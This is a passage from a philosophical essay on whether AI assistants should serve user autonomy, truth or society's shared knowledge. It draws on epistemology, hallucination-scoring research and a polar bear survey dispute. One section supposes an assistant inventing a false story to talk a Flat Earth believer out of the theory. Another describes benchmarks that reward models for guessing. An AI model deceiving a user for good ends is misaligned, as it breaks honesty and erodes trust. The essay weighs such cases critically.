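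One might hope that her skill will pay for itself in true beliefs later. Suppose that Maria, working alone, would answer 40 per cent of questions correctly after a year of deferring and 70 per cent after a year of guidance. Let p be the share of later questions that she has to answer without the assistant. If she keeps the same habits, her expected share of true beliefs is:

Deferring: 0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p

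Guided reasoning: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.70p

These are equal when p is 0.4. Deferring leaves Maria with more true beliefs if she faces fewer than 40 per cent of her questions alone.

She could instead spend a year learning, then defer to the assistant while using her skill to catch its mistakes. If she catches half of them and never rejects a correct answer, she gains 2.5 true beliefs for every 100 questions. She would need 1,600 questions to make up for the 40 true beliefs she went without in the first year. The result depends on these numbers, and one serious mistake about her pension could matter more than 40 trivial ones. Still, where an assistant is reliable and nearly always available, future accuracy is a weak reason to prefer independence.

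Defenders of autonomy then have to say that thinking for oneself is worth having some false beliefs. That is plausible for politics or religion, where a person who took every opinion from a very reliable adviser would seem to be missing something, but hardly anyone would say it about drug doses.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which users by default give great weight to an AI system with a well-established advantage, but still consider their own reasons. If Maria remembers that she worked abroad for three years, which the assistant may not have considered, she can ask again or weigh that fact against its answer herself. This keeps her active with little loss of accuracy, provided she steps in only when she has something to add. If she overrules the assistant whenever she disagrees with it, her accuracy falls back to the 75 per cent she achieves alone.

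### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig would think that Maria should usually defer. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he might never be able to follow the proof of relativity. He argues that such beliefs can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for them. He calls thinking for oneself about everything a "romantic ideal" that would leave people with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Checking the experts doesn't remove the dependence, since a patient who wants to check a cardiologist has to ask other doctors.

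This defeats the ideal of relying on nobody, but an assistant can still support independence. Hardwig says he can and does choose where to establish his intellectual autonomy. An assistant could help people reason for themselves in the areas they choose and give plain answers elsewhere. The choice may also depend on a person's role. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that autonomy remains a fitting ideal for people who serve as experts. If so, a student who plans to become a historian has more reason to want guidance in reasoning through history questions than an engineering student who needs one history credit.

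On Hardwig's account, a layperson who defers to an expert also needs good reasons to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's fluent answer guarantees neither. Even when users only want an answer, the assistant should therefore make clear where its claims come from and which of them experts dispute. This protects a modest independence, in which users have some idea of whom to trust about what.

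### Skills people can afford to lose

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill is therefore disempowering only if the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. People who use GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard this as disempowering. Drafting essays may be another skill that people can lose without being disempowered.

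The comparison depends on how people discover their mistakes. If GPS sends a driver to the wrong town, the driver finds out on arrival, but someone who accepts a bad argument may never find out. People need to be able to assess arguments to catch errors, including an assistant's, so by Sharma and colleagues' standard, losing this skill can disempower them. It is less clear that anyone has to write essays to keep it, since some people might keep it just as well through reading and debate.

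People can also be disempowered without losing any skills. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment about a development project, but the draft doesn't reflect their position. They had the skills to write it themselves, so an assistant judged only by its effect on skills would pass. User ratings might not reveal this failure either, because conversations with this kind of risk received more approval than average.

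Sharma and colleagues add that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it means well. An AI would presumably run this risk if it decided for a user that learning to write matters more than a free evening.

### Lessons nobody asked for

Marchal and colleagues concede that users may find extra perspectives irrelevant or pedantic. An adult who requests a cover letter and is asked "What are you hoping to convey?" may feel treated like a pupil. The condition "if the user so wishes" addresses this complaint, because the assistant then prompts reflection only in people who want it.

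Many people may never have had the chance to say whether they want an AI to serve their long-term understanding and independence. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to give them that chance. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals. A student could tell an assistant in September that they want to do all their own drafting, while a classmate could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions. The developer would have to respect the classmate's choice even if it looked like a mistake.

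With this condition, serving the user's long-term good is much closer to following their preferences. The two still differ when the user has expressed no preference or conflicting ones. If the student has said nothing, the assistant can ask once whether they want a draft or help writing their own. If they asked in September to do their own drafting but demand an essay in November, the assistant can remind them of the earlier request and, if they insist, write the essay. Continuing to refuse would be justified only if the student had also agreed to that, since a student can want to learn without wanting the assistant to override later requests.

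Consent doesn't guarantee a good result by every standard. Imagine that the Flat Earth user asks the assistant for questions but no verdicts, so that they can work through the theory independently. The assistant asks how a flat Earth would explain lunar eclipses and why ships disappear hull first. The user thinks hard, rejects several bad arguments and still concludes that the Earth is flat. Someone who cares most about autonomy may regret the conclusion but can hardly fault the assistant for leaving the reasoning to the user, as requested, while someone who cares most about truth would say that it should have told them the answer.

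## The case for aiming at truth, and what truth leaves undecided

Those who want assistants to aim at truth argue that someone who thinks hard and rejects several bad arguments has still missed the point of inquiry if they conclude that the Earth is flat. On this view, developers owe everyone accuracy, whatever a particular user prefers. Users may choose how long or how friendly an answer is, but not what it presents as true.

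The philosophical theory behind this is veritism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). It treats true belief as the fundamental epistemic good and false belief as the fundamental harm. On this view, careful reasoning, a free press and peer review are epistemically valuable because they tend to produce true beliefs. Goldman also proposed scoring people's beliefs on yes-or-no questions that interest them. A person scores 1 for believing the true answer, 0.5 for having no opinion and 0 for believing the false answer. We can then compare two practices, such as two ways of designing an assistant, by adding up the scores of the people each one affects.

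This scoring works the same way for one user and for a million, so truth looks like a target that could serve both individuals and society. It also stays fixed when users change. A year of ready-made essays may alter what a student thinks about drafting, but talking about the Flat Earth theory doesn't alter the shape of the planet. For many questions, a developer can also check an answer against the world without guessing what the user wants deep down.

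### Truthfulness as a standard for AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made an early and detailed case for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Language models were much less capable then, and GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues worried more about later systems. A system that chooses its statements for their effect on sales might select very effective falsehoods, even if nobody intended it to deceive, and it could tell a different one to each of millions of people.

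They distinguish honesty, which means saying only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying only what is true. They prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because a judge can check a statement against the facts without deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also argue that if training rewards a false statement and checks for honesty, a system can satisfy both requirements by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

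Since no system can be right every time, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard can rise as the technology improves. It can also be stricter than the one people apply to each other, because an AI system's statements are easier to monitor and its freedom to lie is less worth protecting.

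They argue that individuals who believe a truthful system avoid being deceived. They also see a less direct benefit. People who can't tell true statements from false ones can protect themselves only by doubting both, but if AI systems were reliably truthful, people could reasonably trust them, and scientists or the two sides of a business deal could build on what the systems told them.

Goldman's measure concerns what people end up believing, while Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehoods applies only to what a system says. Imagine 100 people who each ask a different yes-or-no question, which an assistant has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. If it declines, they all ask a forum that is right 40 per cent of the time. On Goldman's scale, answering scores 60 on average and declining scores 40, because the people the assistant turns away still form beliefs from the forum.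 A strict standard for statements may still require the assistant to decline.

Developers have also adopted the language of truth-seeking. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes a chapter called "Seek the truth together". But the company's guidance on what to do under uncertainty is little more than a ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, although Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and a system needs this information to decide whether to answer.

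### How sure is sure enough?

In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James argued that knowing the truth and avoiding error are different aims, and that a person can put either one first. Someone could avoid all mistakes by believing nothing, or pick up a great many truths by believing everything they heard. James was answering W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this attitude came from a fear of being fooled, which evidence alone could neither justify nor refute.

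Isaac Levi turned this choice into a rule in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). In a simple case with n equally informative rival answers, an inquirer rejects every answer whose probability is below q/n, where q is between 0 and 1 and is higher for bolder inquirers. Suppose a gardener's tomato leaves have turned yellow, and the probable causes are overwatering (70 per cent), a lack of nitrogen (15), a virus (10) and a mite (5). With q at 1, the cut-off is 25 per cent and the inquirer concludes that the cause is overwatering. With q at 0.5, the cut-off is 12.5 per cent and the inquirer concludes that it is overwatering or a lack of nitrogen. With q at 0.1, the inquirer rules nothing out. The three inquirers reach different conclusions even though they have the same evidence and care only about truth and error.

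Richard Pettigrew argues in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) that a range of attitudes to epistemic risk is rational, so two people with the same evidence can hold different beliefs without either making a mistake. If he is right, developers can't work out how bold an AI should be from the requirements of rationality alone.

A language model can't avoid the choice by learning everything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same research, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. The misclassification rate is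 high for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to invent an answer for at least 20 per cent of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give no credit for that answer. A model that guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. When a model is asked for a date, the same scoring favours guessing "September 30" over giving a safer but vaguer answer like "sometime in autumn".

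Their remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1. A model with probability p of being right can then expect an answer to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. The rule is therefore to answer only when confidence exceeds t. With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, with t at 0.75 it is 3, and with t at 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, but the formula yields 3, as in the 2026 version.)

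The choice of t can change which of two systems is better. Out of 100 questions, system A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 3/7 | 0.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 30 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | 0 |

The tie at 0.3 makes sense if A is B with guesses added. On the 50 questions that B does not answer, A gets 15 right and 35 wrong, so its guesses are right 30 per cent of the time and raise its score only if t is below 0.3. At a penalty of 9, B does no better than a system that never answers, because only 90 per cent of B's answers are right.

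Kalai and colleagues note that penalising errors creates the same incentives as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Goldman's scale also sets a value for t, because it gives 0.5 for having no opinion. If people believe what an assistant tells them and otherwise stay undecided, his scale favours answering whenever the assistant is more likely right than wrong, which seems reasonable for a pub quiz but reckless for the dose of a drug.

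### What happens when errors cost something

Kalai and colleagues tested how stated penalties affect models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tried a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. Without a stated penalty, this method reduced errors but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who cared about the usual accuracy score would have rejected it. When the instructions stated how abstentions would count, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.)

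The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the error-reducing method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment used default settings and wasn't designed to rank the models, but it shows that telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't ensure that it estimates its own confidence correctly.

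Newer models do better on a benchmark with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions and is scored from −100 to 100. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, and declining to answer is not penalized, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. By early October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

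Fable 5.1, however, came first for accuracy, with 68 per cent of its answers right. Its index of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for accuracy, and the third-placed model scored 66 per cent, so Carbon can't have got more than about 12 per cent wrong. Fable 5.1 resembles system A and Carbon resembles system B, although both answer far more questions correctly. The two rankings differed in a similar way in the spring, when Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57 per cent, but third on the index, with 20.

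A developer who cared only about avoiding error could do so easily. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than refusals or partly right ones. In an earlier edition of the table, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. When it failed to give a correct answer, it almost always refused or gave a partly right one. That is admirable, but of limited help to someone who needs an answer.

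These scores don't show that a penalty of 1 is correct. Kalai and colleagues say that the right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. The direction of the error can also matter, because overstating the weight limit is more dangerous than understating it. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match penalties to real harms but consider this impractical for benchmarks, so they ask only that the instructions state the threshold, even an arbitrary one. This is sensible for a test, but in ordinary use people don't attach a penalty to their questions, so the developer has to choose a default or estimate what the user would want (the number r_u in Clark and colleagues' profile plays a similar role).

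One way to avoid choosing for the user is to report a level of confidence. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (MIT News, 2026) describes RLCR, a method that trains models to report how confident they are. When a model produced several candidate answers, choosing the one with the highest reported confidence improved accuracy, so the figures were informative. A gardener told "probably overwatering, about 70 per cent" can decide whether that is enough to stop watering. But people would soon tire of a percentage after every sentence, and the assistant would still have to decide which possibilities to mention, which depends on what truths matter.

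### Which truths are worth telling

There are far too many truths for an assistant to tell someone all of them. It could answer a question about the Flat Earth theory with 500 accurate sentences about when its proponents were born and where they lived. The user would gain 500 true beliefs, but a single sentence explaining why ships disappear hull first would be much more useful to someone trying to work out whether the theory is right.

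Goldman's scale avoids the worst of this because it applies to questions that interest somebody. Philip Kitcher makes the point more fully in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argues that science seeks significant truths rather than truth as such, and that significance depends on human purposes and curiosity. He compares theories to maps. A city's underground map and its street map can both be accurate, yet each leaves out most of what the other shows. No single map could include everything worth knowing about the city, because what is worth including depends on whether the reader wants to change trains or find a pub.

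The same judgement is built into benchmarks meant to measure only factual reliability. *AA-Omniscience* covers 42 topics that Artificial Analysis describes as economically relevant, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. That choice is reasonable for companies buying AI services, but a benchmark written by local historians or bird-watchers would have equally true answers and might rank the models differently.

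Significance also matters in judging negligence. If an assistant gives the correct chemical formula for ibuprofen but leaves out the warning about kidneys, it has said nothing false. People would still call the answer bad because it omits something a person taking the drug needs to know. Truth alone can't explain this judgment, since the formula and the warning are both true.

### When truth, knowledge and understanding come apart

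People who say that an assistant should aim at truth often want more than true belief. System A's 15 lucky guesses are true, and a user who believes one of them gets the full point on Goldman's scale. But most people would hesitate to say that this user knows the answer, because knowledge seems to require a source that isn't right merely by luck. Marchal and colleagues take a similar view of AI systems. They think a system can produce justified outputs without any grasp of truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably.

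It is harder to say why knowledge should be worth more than true belief. Philosophers call this the swamping problem. A cup of coffee tastes no better because it came from a reliable machine, and a true belief seems no truer because it came from a reliable source. One reply is that someone who has found a reliable assistant can also expect good answers to later questions. Someone who got one lucky answer from an unreliable assistant may be worse off, because they now trust it.

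Understanding can also conflict with truth, as when teachers let beginners believe that Newton's mechanics is complete. Boge notes that several philosophers think a theory can improve understanding while containing many falsehoods, and perhaps because of them. An assistant that never simplified in this way would be more accurate but would teach less well. It can usually avoid the conflict by saying that the account is simplified, although a beginner may not yet be able to understand how it differs from the truth.

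Boge calls truth, knowledge and understanding epistemically final values, meaning that science may seek them for their own sake. Other values, such as simplicity or predictive accuracy, are instrumental: scientists value them as a means to the final ones. Which final value has priority depends on the research. Someone looking for a plausible new hypothesis may be satisfied with one that is likely to be true, while someone trying to establish that a new phenomenon exists needs knowledge.

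He then describes two levels of misalignment. At level one, researchers knowingly give a machine-learning system an objective that doesn't match the final value of their project, and settle for an instrumental value instead. At level two, the mismatch is unintentional.

AlphaFold2 is his example of level one. Biologists divide protein folding into several questions, including which forces determine the folded shape, how a protein reaches it so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2 answers only the last. During training, it received a penalty that depended mainly on how far the atoms in its predicted structure were from their positions in the real one. No part of the penalty concerned the mechanism of folding, and AlphaFold2's developers knew this.

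Boge isn't much troubled by this case. Biologists gained knowledge of protein structures, which is valuable even though it isn't the understanding they also wanted. Prediction was a recognised part of the problem, so the system had the right objective for that part. There is also some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned something about mechanisms. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it single sequences together with decoy structures, so it couldn't rely on the evolutionary data it normally uses, and its confidence still tracked how close each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned something like the energy function that makes proteins settle into one shape.

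His example of level two comes from particle physics. Researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on simulated pictures of ordinary particle jets. A badly rebuilt picture was supposed to indicate unknown physics. The results looked promising until another group swapped the two kinds of data, so that the former anomalies became the ordinary pictures. The network then failed to detect the new anomalies. The training objective had rewarded it for reconstructing bright pixels, and the original anomalies had been more complicated pictures. Physicists could have mistaken a detector of complexity for a detector of new phenomena for a long time.

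Boge limits his argument to science, but his distinction is also useful for assistants. Suppose a developer offers a tool that writes accurate essays and says that students won't learn to write by using it. The mismatch with a student's wish to understand is then at level one, and the student can see what they are giving up. If the developer instead believes that high accuracy scores show that students are learning, the mismatch is at level two, and nobody will look for the problem. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise are plausibly another case of level two, because developers wanted models that people could rely on but rewarded guessing for years.

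Boge's reasoning is difficult to apply to AI, though. A research project usually has an aim that its members can state, and Boge uses that aim to decide which value has priority. When someone types "Explain how vaccines work", the aim could be to settle an argument, pass an exam or decide about a child's vaccination appointment. Truth serves all of these aims to some extent, but the exam requires understanding, and the argument might need only one well-sourced fact.

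### Trading one false belief for many true ones

Any theory on which we should maximise true belief has to consider cases where accepting one false belief would lead to many true ones. Selim Berker objects to such theories on this ground in "Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions" (2013). In an example he adapts from Richard Fumerton, a scientist who has good reasons to be an atheist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is a hopeless liar and can get the money only by actually coming to believe in God. The grant would allow the scientist to make discoveries and gain many important true beliefs, in exchange for a single false one if God does not exist.

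It seems absurd to say that this justifies the scientist's belief in God. Berker compares the mistake to one that critics find in utilitarianism. They say that by allowing gains to some people to outweigh a loss to another, utilitarianism ignores the fact that people are separate. A theory that adds up true beliefs likewise ignores the fact that propositions are separate. Whether it is reasonable to believe that God exists depends on the evidence about God, and discoveries in chemistry can't make up for a lack of it.

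An assistant faces a version of this choice whenever a lie would work better than the truth. Our Flat Earth user distrusts official science, so the assistant invents a story about a group of believers who launched a balloon, measured the curve of the horizon and publicly changed their minds. The user believes the story, gives up the Flat Earth theory and 20 other false beliefs that depended on it, and accepts the truth about each. On Goldman's scale, the user gains 21 points for these changes and loses half a point for believing the balloon story, about which they previously had no opinion, for a net gain of 20.5 points.

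A veritist can reply that the sum is incomplete. By Joshi's argument about spillovers, the user may draw further false conclusions from the story, such as about how easily Flat Earth groups change their minds. A user who discovers the lie may return to the theory with more conviction, and anyone who hears about it has a reason to distrust everything else the assistant says. These are good reasons to expect that lying will usually reduce true belief overall, but they don't count against the lie in the rare case where nobody will ever find out. A system that is better than people at predicting the consequences of its statements might find more such cases than we would like.

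A veritist might also say that Berker's objection is about belief, while an assistant's statement is an action, and we often judge actions by their results. A judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury to get a more accurate verdict, and few people find that absurd. But the judge withholds evidence under public rules and doesn't invent any. The user who heard the balloon story wanted to know whether it happened, and they can't learn that from their other true beliefs.

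### Weighting truths, or ruling out falsehoods

Defenders of truth as a target have two main ways to deal with these problems. One is to keep adding up true beliefs but to give each a weight that reflects how much it matters to the person asking. In place of a plain total, the assistant would aim for the highest value of

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is the score for each question on a scale like Goldman's and w is the weight of that question. The 500 facts about newsletters then count for almost nothing and the kidney warning counts for a great deal. Weights can also explain why a mistake about a dose needs a stricter threshold than a mistake about a film.

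However, truth can't determine how much weight each fact should get. A patient with a cold who asks whether antibiotics will help mostly cares about feeling better soon. Needless use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, but that matters much more to other people, including people who will fall ill years from now. If the assistant uses the weights the patient would give, it is following the user's preferences. If it uses the weights the patient would give after learning more medicine, it is serving something closer to the user's long-term good. If it gives resistance a large weight because everyone needs the public to know about it, it is serving society. Three developers who each chose a different option could all say they aim at significant truth, yet disagree about whether to mention resistance at all.

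Weighting beliefs by importance doesn't answer Berker's objection either. If the beliefs that depend on the Flat Earth theory matter enough to the user, a weighted sum favours the balloon story even more strongly.

The other approach is to treat truthfulness as a constraint rather than a quantity to maximise. An assistant must not assert what it has good reason to think false, even if doing so would produce many true beliefs or prevent a greater number of lies by others. Evans and colleagues propose a standard of this kind, which judges a statement by whether it was negligent, not by its effects. The constraint rules out the balloon story without counting the true and false beliefs it would produce. It also gives the assistant no reason to fill answers with trivia, since it does not require maximising true beliefs.

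This seems the better reply, and it captures much of what people mean when they say that everyone deserves the truth. It also requires much less of an assistant. A system that says nothing satisfies the constraint, so developers need some further aim to explain why it should speak. For the student, an accurate essay and a set of probing questions satisfy the constraint equally well. The Flat Earth user could get a long account of what proponents claim, properly attributed, or a short account followed by the evidence against it, and every sentence of either can be accurate. The choice between them depends on what the user asked for, what would help the user think, or what happens when millions of people read one version instead of the other.

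The constraint also leaves open how sure an assistant must be before it makes a claim. A negligent falsehood is one that was "unacceptably likely to be false", and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Evans and colleagues suggest that special bodies could certify systems and rule on disputed statements. They recognise that political interests might capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that even an honest body might entrench today's mistakes. To reduce these risks, they want the rules to target egregious untruths, avoid relying heavily on past rulings, and leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories as long as they do so truthfully. People who agree that assistants should be truthful can still disagree about these rules for settling disputes over truth.

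## The case for serving society's shared knowledge

W. K. Clifford defended his strict rule about evidence with a story about a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs, talks himself out of his doubts and sends emigrants to sea in it. The ship sinks, the emigrants drown, and he collects the insurance. His belief harmed the emigrants but not him, so a standard based only on what he wanted, or what was good for him, would leave them out.

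Most unfounded beliefs do less damage than that, but they often affect other people. Someone who misidentifies a mushroom may cook it for guests, and people act on their beliefs when they vote or serve on juries, and repeat what they have heard. Those who want AI systems to serve society's knowledge therefore judge an answer by its effect on everyone it reaches, not just the individual user.

Supporters also point to the checked knowledge that everyone draws on. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published tide table comes close. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, because a person who spends an evening correcting a public record does all the work but gets only a small share of the benefit. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that copying a dataset doesn't diminish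 it, but somebody has to curate, document and host it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) extends the argument to learning, which it describes as a public good that people produce in the course of private effort.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment, which people often conflate. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, counting everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. With a chatbot, the company and the user share the operator's role, but it is simplest here to treat the user as the operator.

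Suppose an answer a is worth u(a) to the user and e(a), which may be negative, to everybody else. A directly aligned assistant chooses the answer with the highest u(a). On the simplest way of adding up welfare, a socially aligned one chooses the answer with the highest

u(a) + e(a)

For example, Priya asks for a summary of a study of pollution from a local factory, which she will post to her neighbourhood group. A punchy summary that leaves out how few homes the researchers tested is worth 5 to her, and a qualified one is worth 4. If 300 neighbours read the punchy version and it misleads them, with an average harm of 0.02 each, the total harm is 6. Its overall value is then −1, so the qualified version is better. If only 20 neighbours read it, the harm is 0.4 and the punchy version is better, at 4.6 to 4. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that social alignment means giving each externality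 its proper weight, not reducing every one to zero. The assistant seldom knows how many neighbours will read the summary.

In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark finds out and carries on, they call this a failure of social alignment. If he is dismayed, it is a failure of direct alignment, because the system has damaged something he cares about. Similarly, if Priya would be embarrassed to learn that she had misled her neighbours, the punchy summary served her badly too, and the two kinds of alignment conflict less than they appear to from the numbers.

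The formula doesn't specify what counts as a benefit to a society's knowledge. Marchal and colleagues describe two ideals that could fill the gap.

### Keeping a common record

One ideal is to protect what Marchal and colleagues call the integrity of humanity's shared knowledge base, a baseline of evidence-based claims that anyone can verify. They cite Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas for the idea that democracies depend on such a baseline.

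The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *Truth and Politics*, separates rational truths, such as those of mathematics, from factual truths, such as the fact that Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914. Somebody might prove a lost theorem again, but a fact survives only through witnesses, documents and monuments, and reasoning cannot recover it once it is lost. Her example is the Soviet history books that left out Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution.

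Arendt thought that political opinions could differ widely and still be legitimate as long as they respected the facts, and that "freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed". She retells a story in which someone asks Clemenceau, France's leader at the end of the First World War, who future historians will say was to blame for the war. He says he doesn't know, but they won't say that Belgium invaded Germany. Her worry about free countries was that people habitually treated unwelcome facts as opinions.

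In the German philosopher Habermas's ideal of public debate, citizens settle questions that affect them all by offering reasons that others can examine, not by using rank or force. Two neighbours can't argue this way about closing a school if their AI assistants have given them different enrolment figures.

A model's answers can also differ by language. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes a study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish fighters, the model gave a lower average number in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the result shows that people can be given different facts without asking for them. An assistant that put integrity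 first would give every reader the same figure, with its source, and say how certain it was.

### Who gets to contribute

Kay and colleagues count the airstrike results as an injustice as well as an error. The injustice concerns the other ideal, inclusivity and fairness in how people produce and share knowledge. The term "epistemic injustice" comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who described two forms of it in 2007. In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that people need to make sense of their experience. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which women found hard to explain, even to themselves, before the phrase existed.

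Kay and colleagues illustrate the testimonial kind with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. An assistant that had relied only on official statements would have told people the water was fine. This supports Fricker's claim that epistemic injustice harms everyone, since anyone who discounted the residents also missed a true and useful warning.

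Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI can also cause problems when people give it too much credibility. A model may repeat prejudices in its training data, and readers may then trust it over the people it describes. It may also misrepresent experiences it has no context for. In their example, the image generator Midjourney produced group "selfies" from history in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors smiled broadly at the camera like modern Americans. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) adds that models can mistranslate or overlook what people contribute in less dominant languages.

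Such faults are hard to catch with accuracy tests. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that current models produced fluent, plausible text, with no obvious slurs or arithmetical errors, that still excluded African knowledge traditions. The strongest argument for inclusivity is therefore about knowledge as much as fairness. People in different positions notice different things, so a record that includes only some people's observations will have gaps its keepers can't see.

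### Are Western Hudson Bay's polar bears declining?

An AI following either ideal would have sided with the residents of Flint in the end, because the researchers confirmed that something was wrong. A harder case comes from northern Canada, where Inuit hunters disagree with official surveys about polar bears.

The Government of Nunavut estimated from aerial surveys that the Western Hudson Bay population had 949 polar bears in 2011, 842 in 2016 and 618 in 2021. *Steep Decline in Western Hudson Bay Polar Bears* (Whiteman, 2023) reports a 27 per cent fall over the last five of those years. According to Polar Bears International's *Western Hudson Bay Polar Bears*, an international group of specialists judges the population "very likely declining", and it is about half its size in the 1980s.

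Hunters gave government biologists a different account at meetings in 2024, according to papers in the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board's *Agenda* (2024). One said that everybody in Arviat, a town on the bay, would report more bears. Families had stopped camping in tents because of the bears. Hunters also said that the survey method missed bears far out at sea, and a man who had flown with the crew said that they had missed bears on two of the days.

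At the same meetings, the biologists presented a federal genetic study that found bears had moved into neighbouring Southern Hudson Bay in 2021. The combined estimates for the two areas are 1,892, 1,622 and 1,621. The territorial government attributes the western drop "largely" to this movement in its submission, but only "partially" in its summary of the meetings.

The movement makes the 27 per cent figure a poor headline, but it doesn't show that bear numbers have increased. The combined estimate fell by 270 between 2011 and 2016 and then held steady, though the match to within one bear must be partly luck, since the crew in 2021 saw only 194 bears in the western area. The hunters and the scientists could both be right. The 2021 survey placed only 8 per cent of the western bears in Nunavut, so numbers near Inuit towns could rise while the total fell. One hunter suggested that climate change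 was probably keeping bears from their usual summer areas.

Suppose a journalist asks an assistant whether the population is declining. The two ideals might lead to these answers:

| | Integrity first | Inclusivity first |
|---|---|---|
| Says | Probably declining over the long term, though movement explains much of the latest drop | Surveys suggest fewer bears, Inuit hunters report more, and they disagree about how to count |
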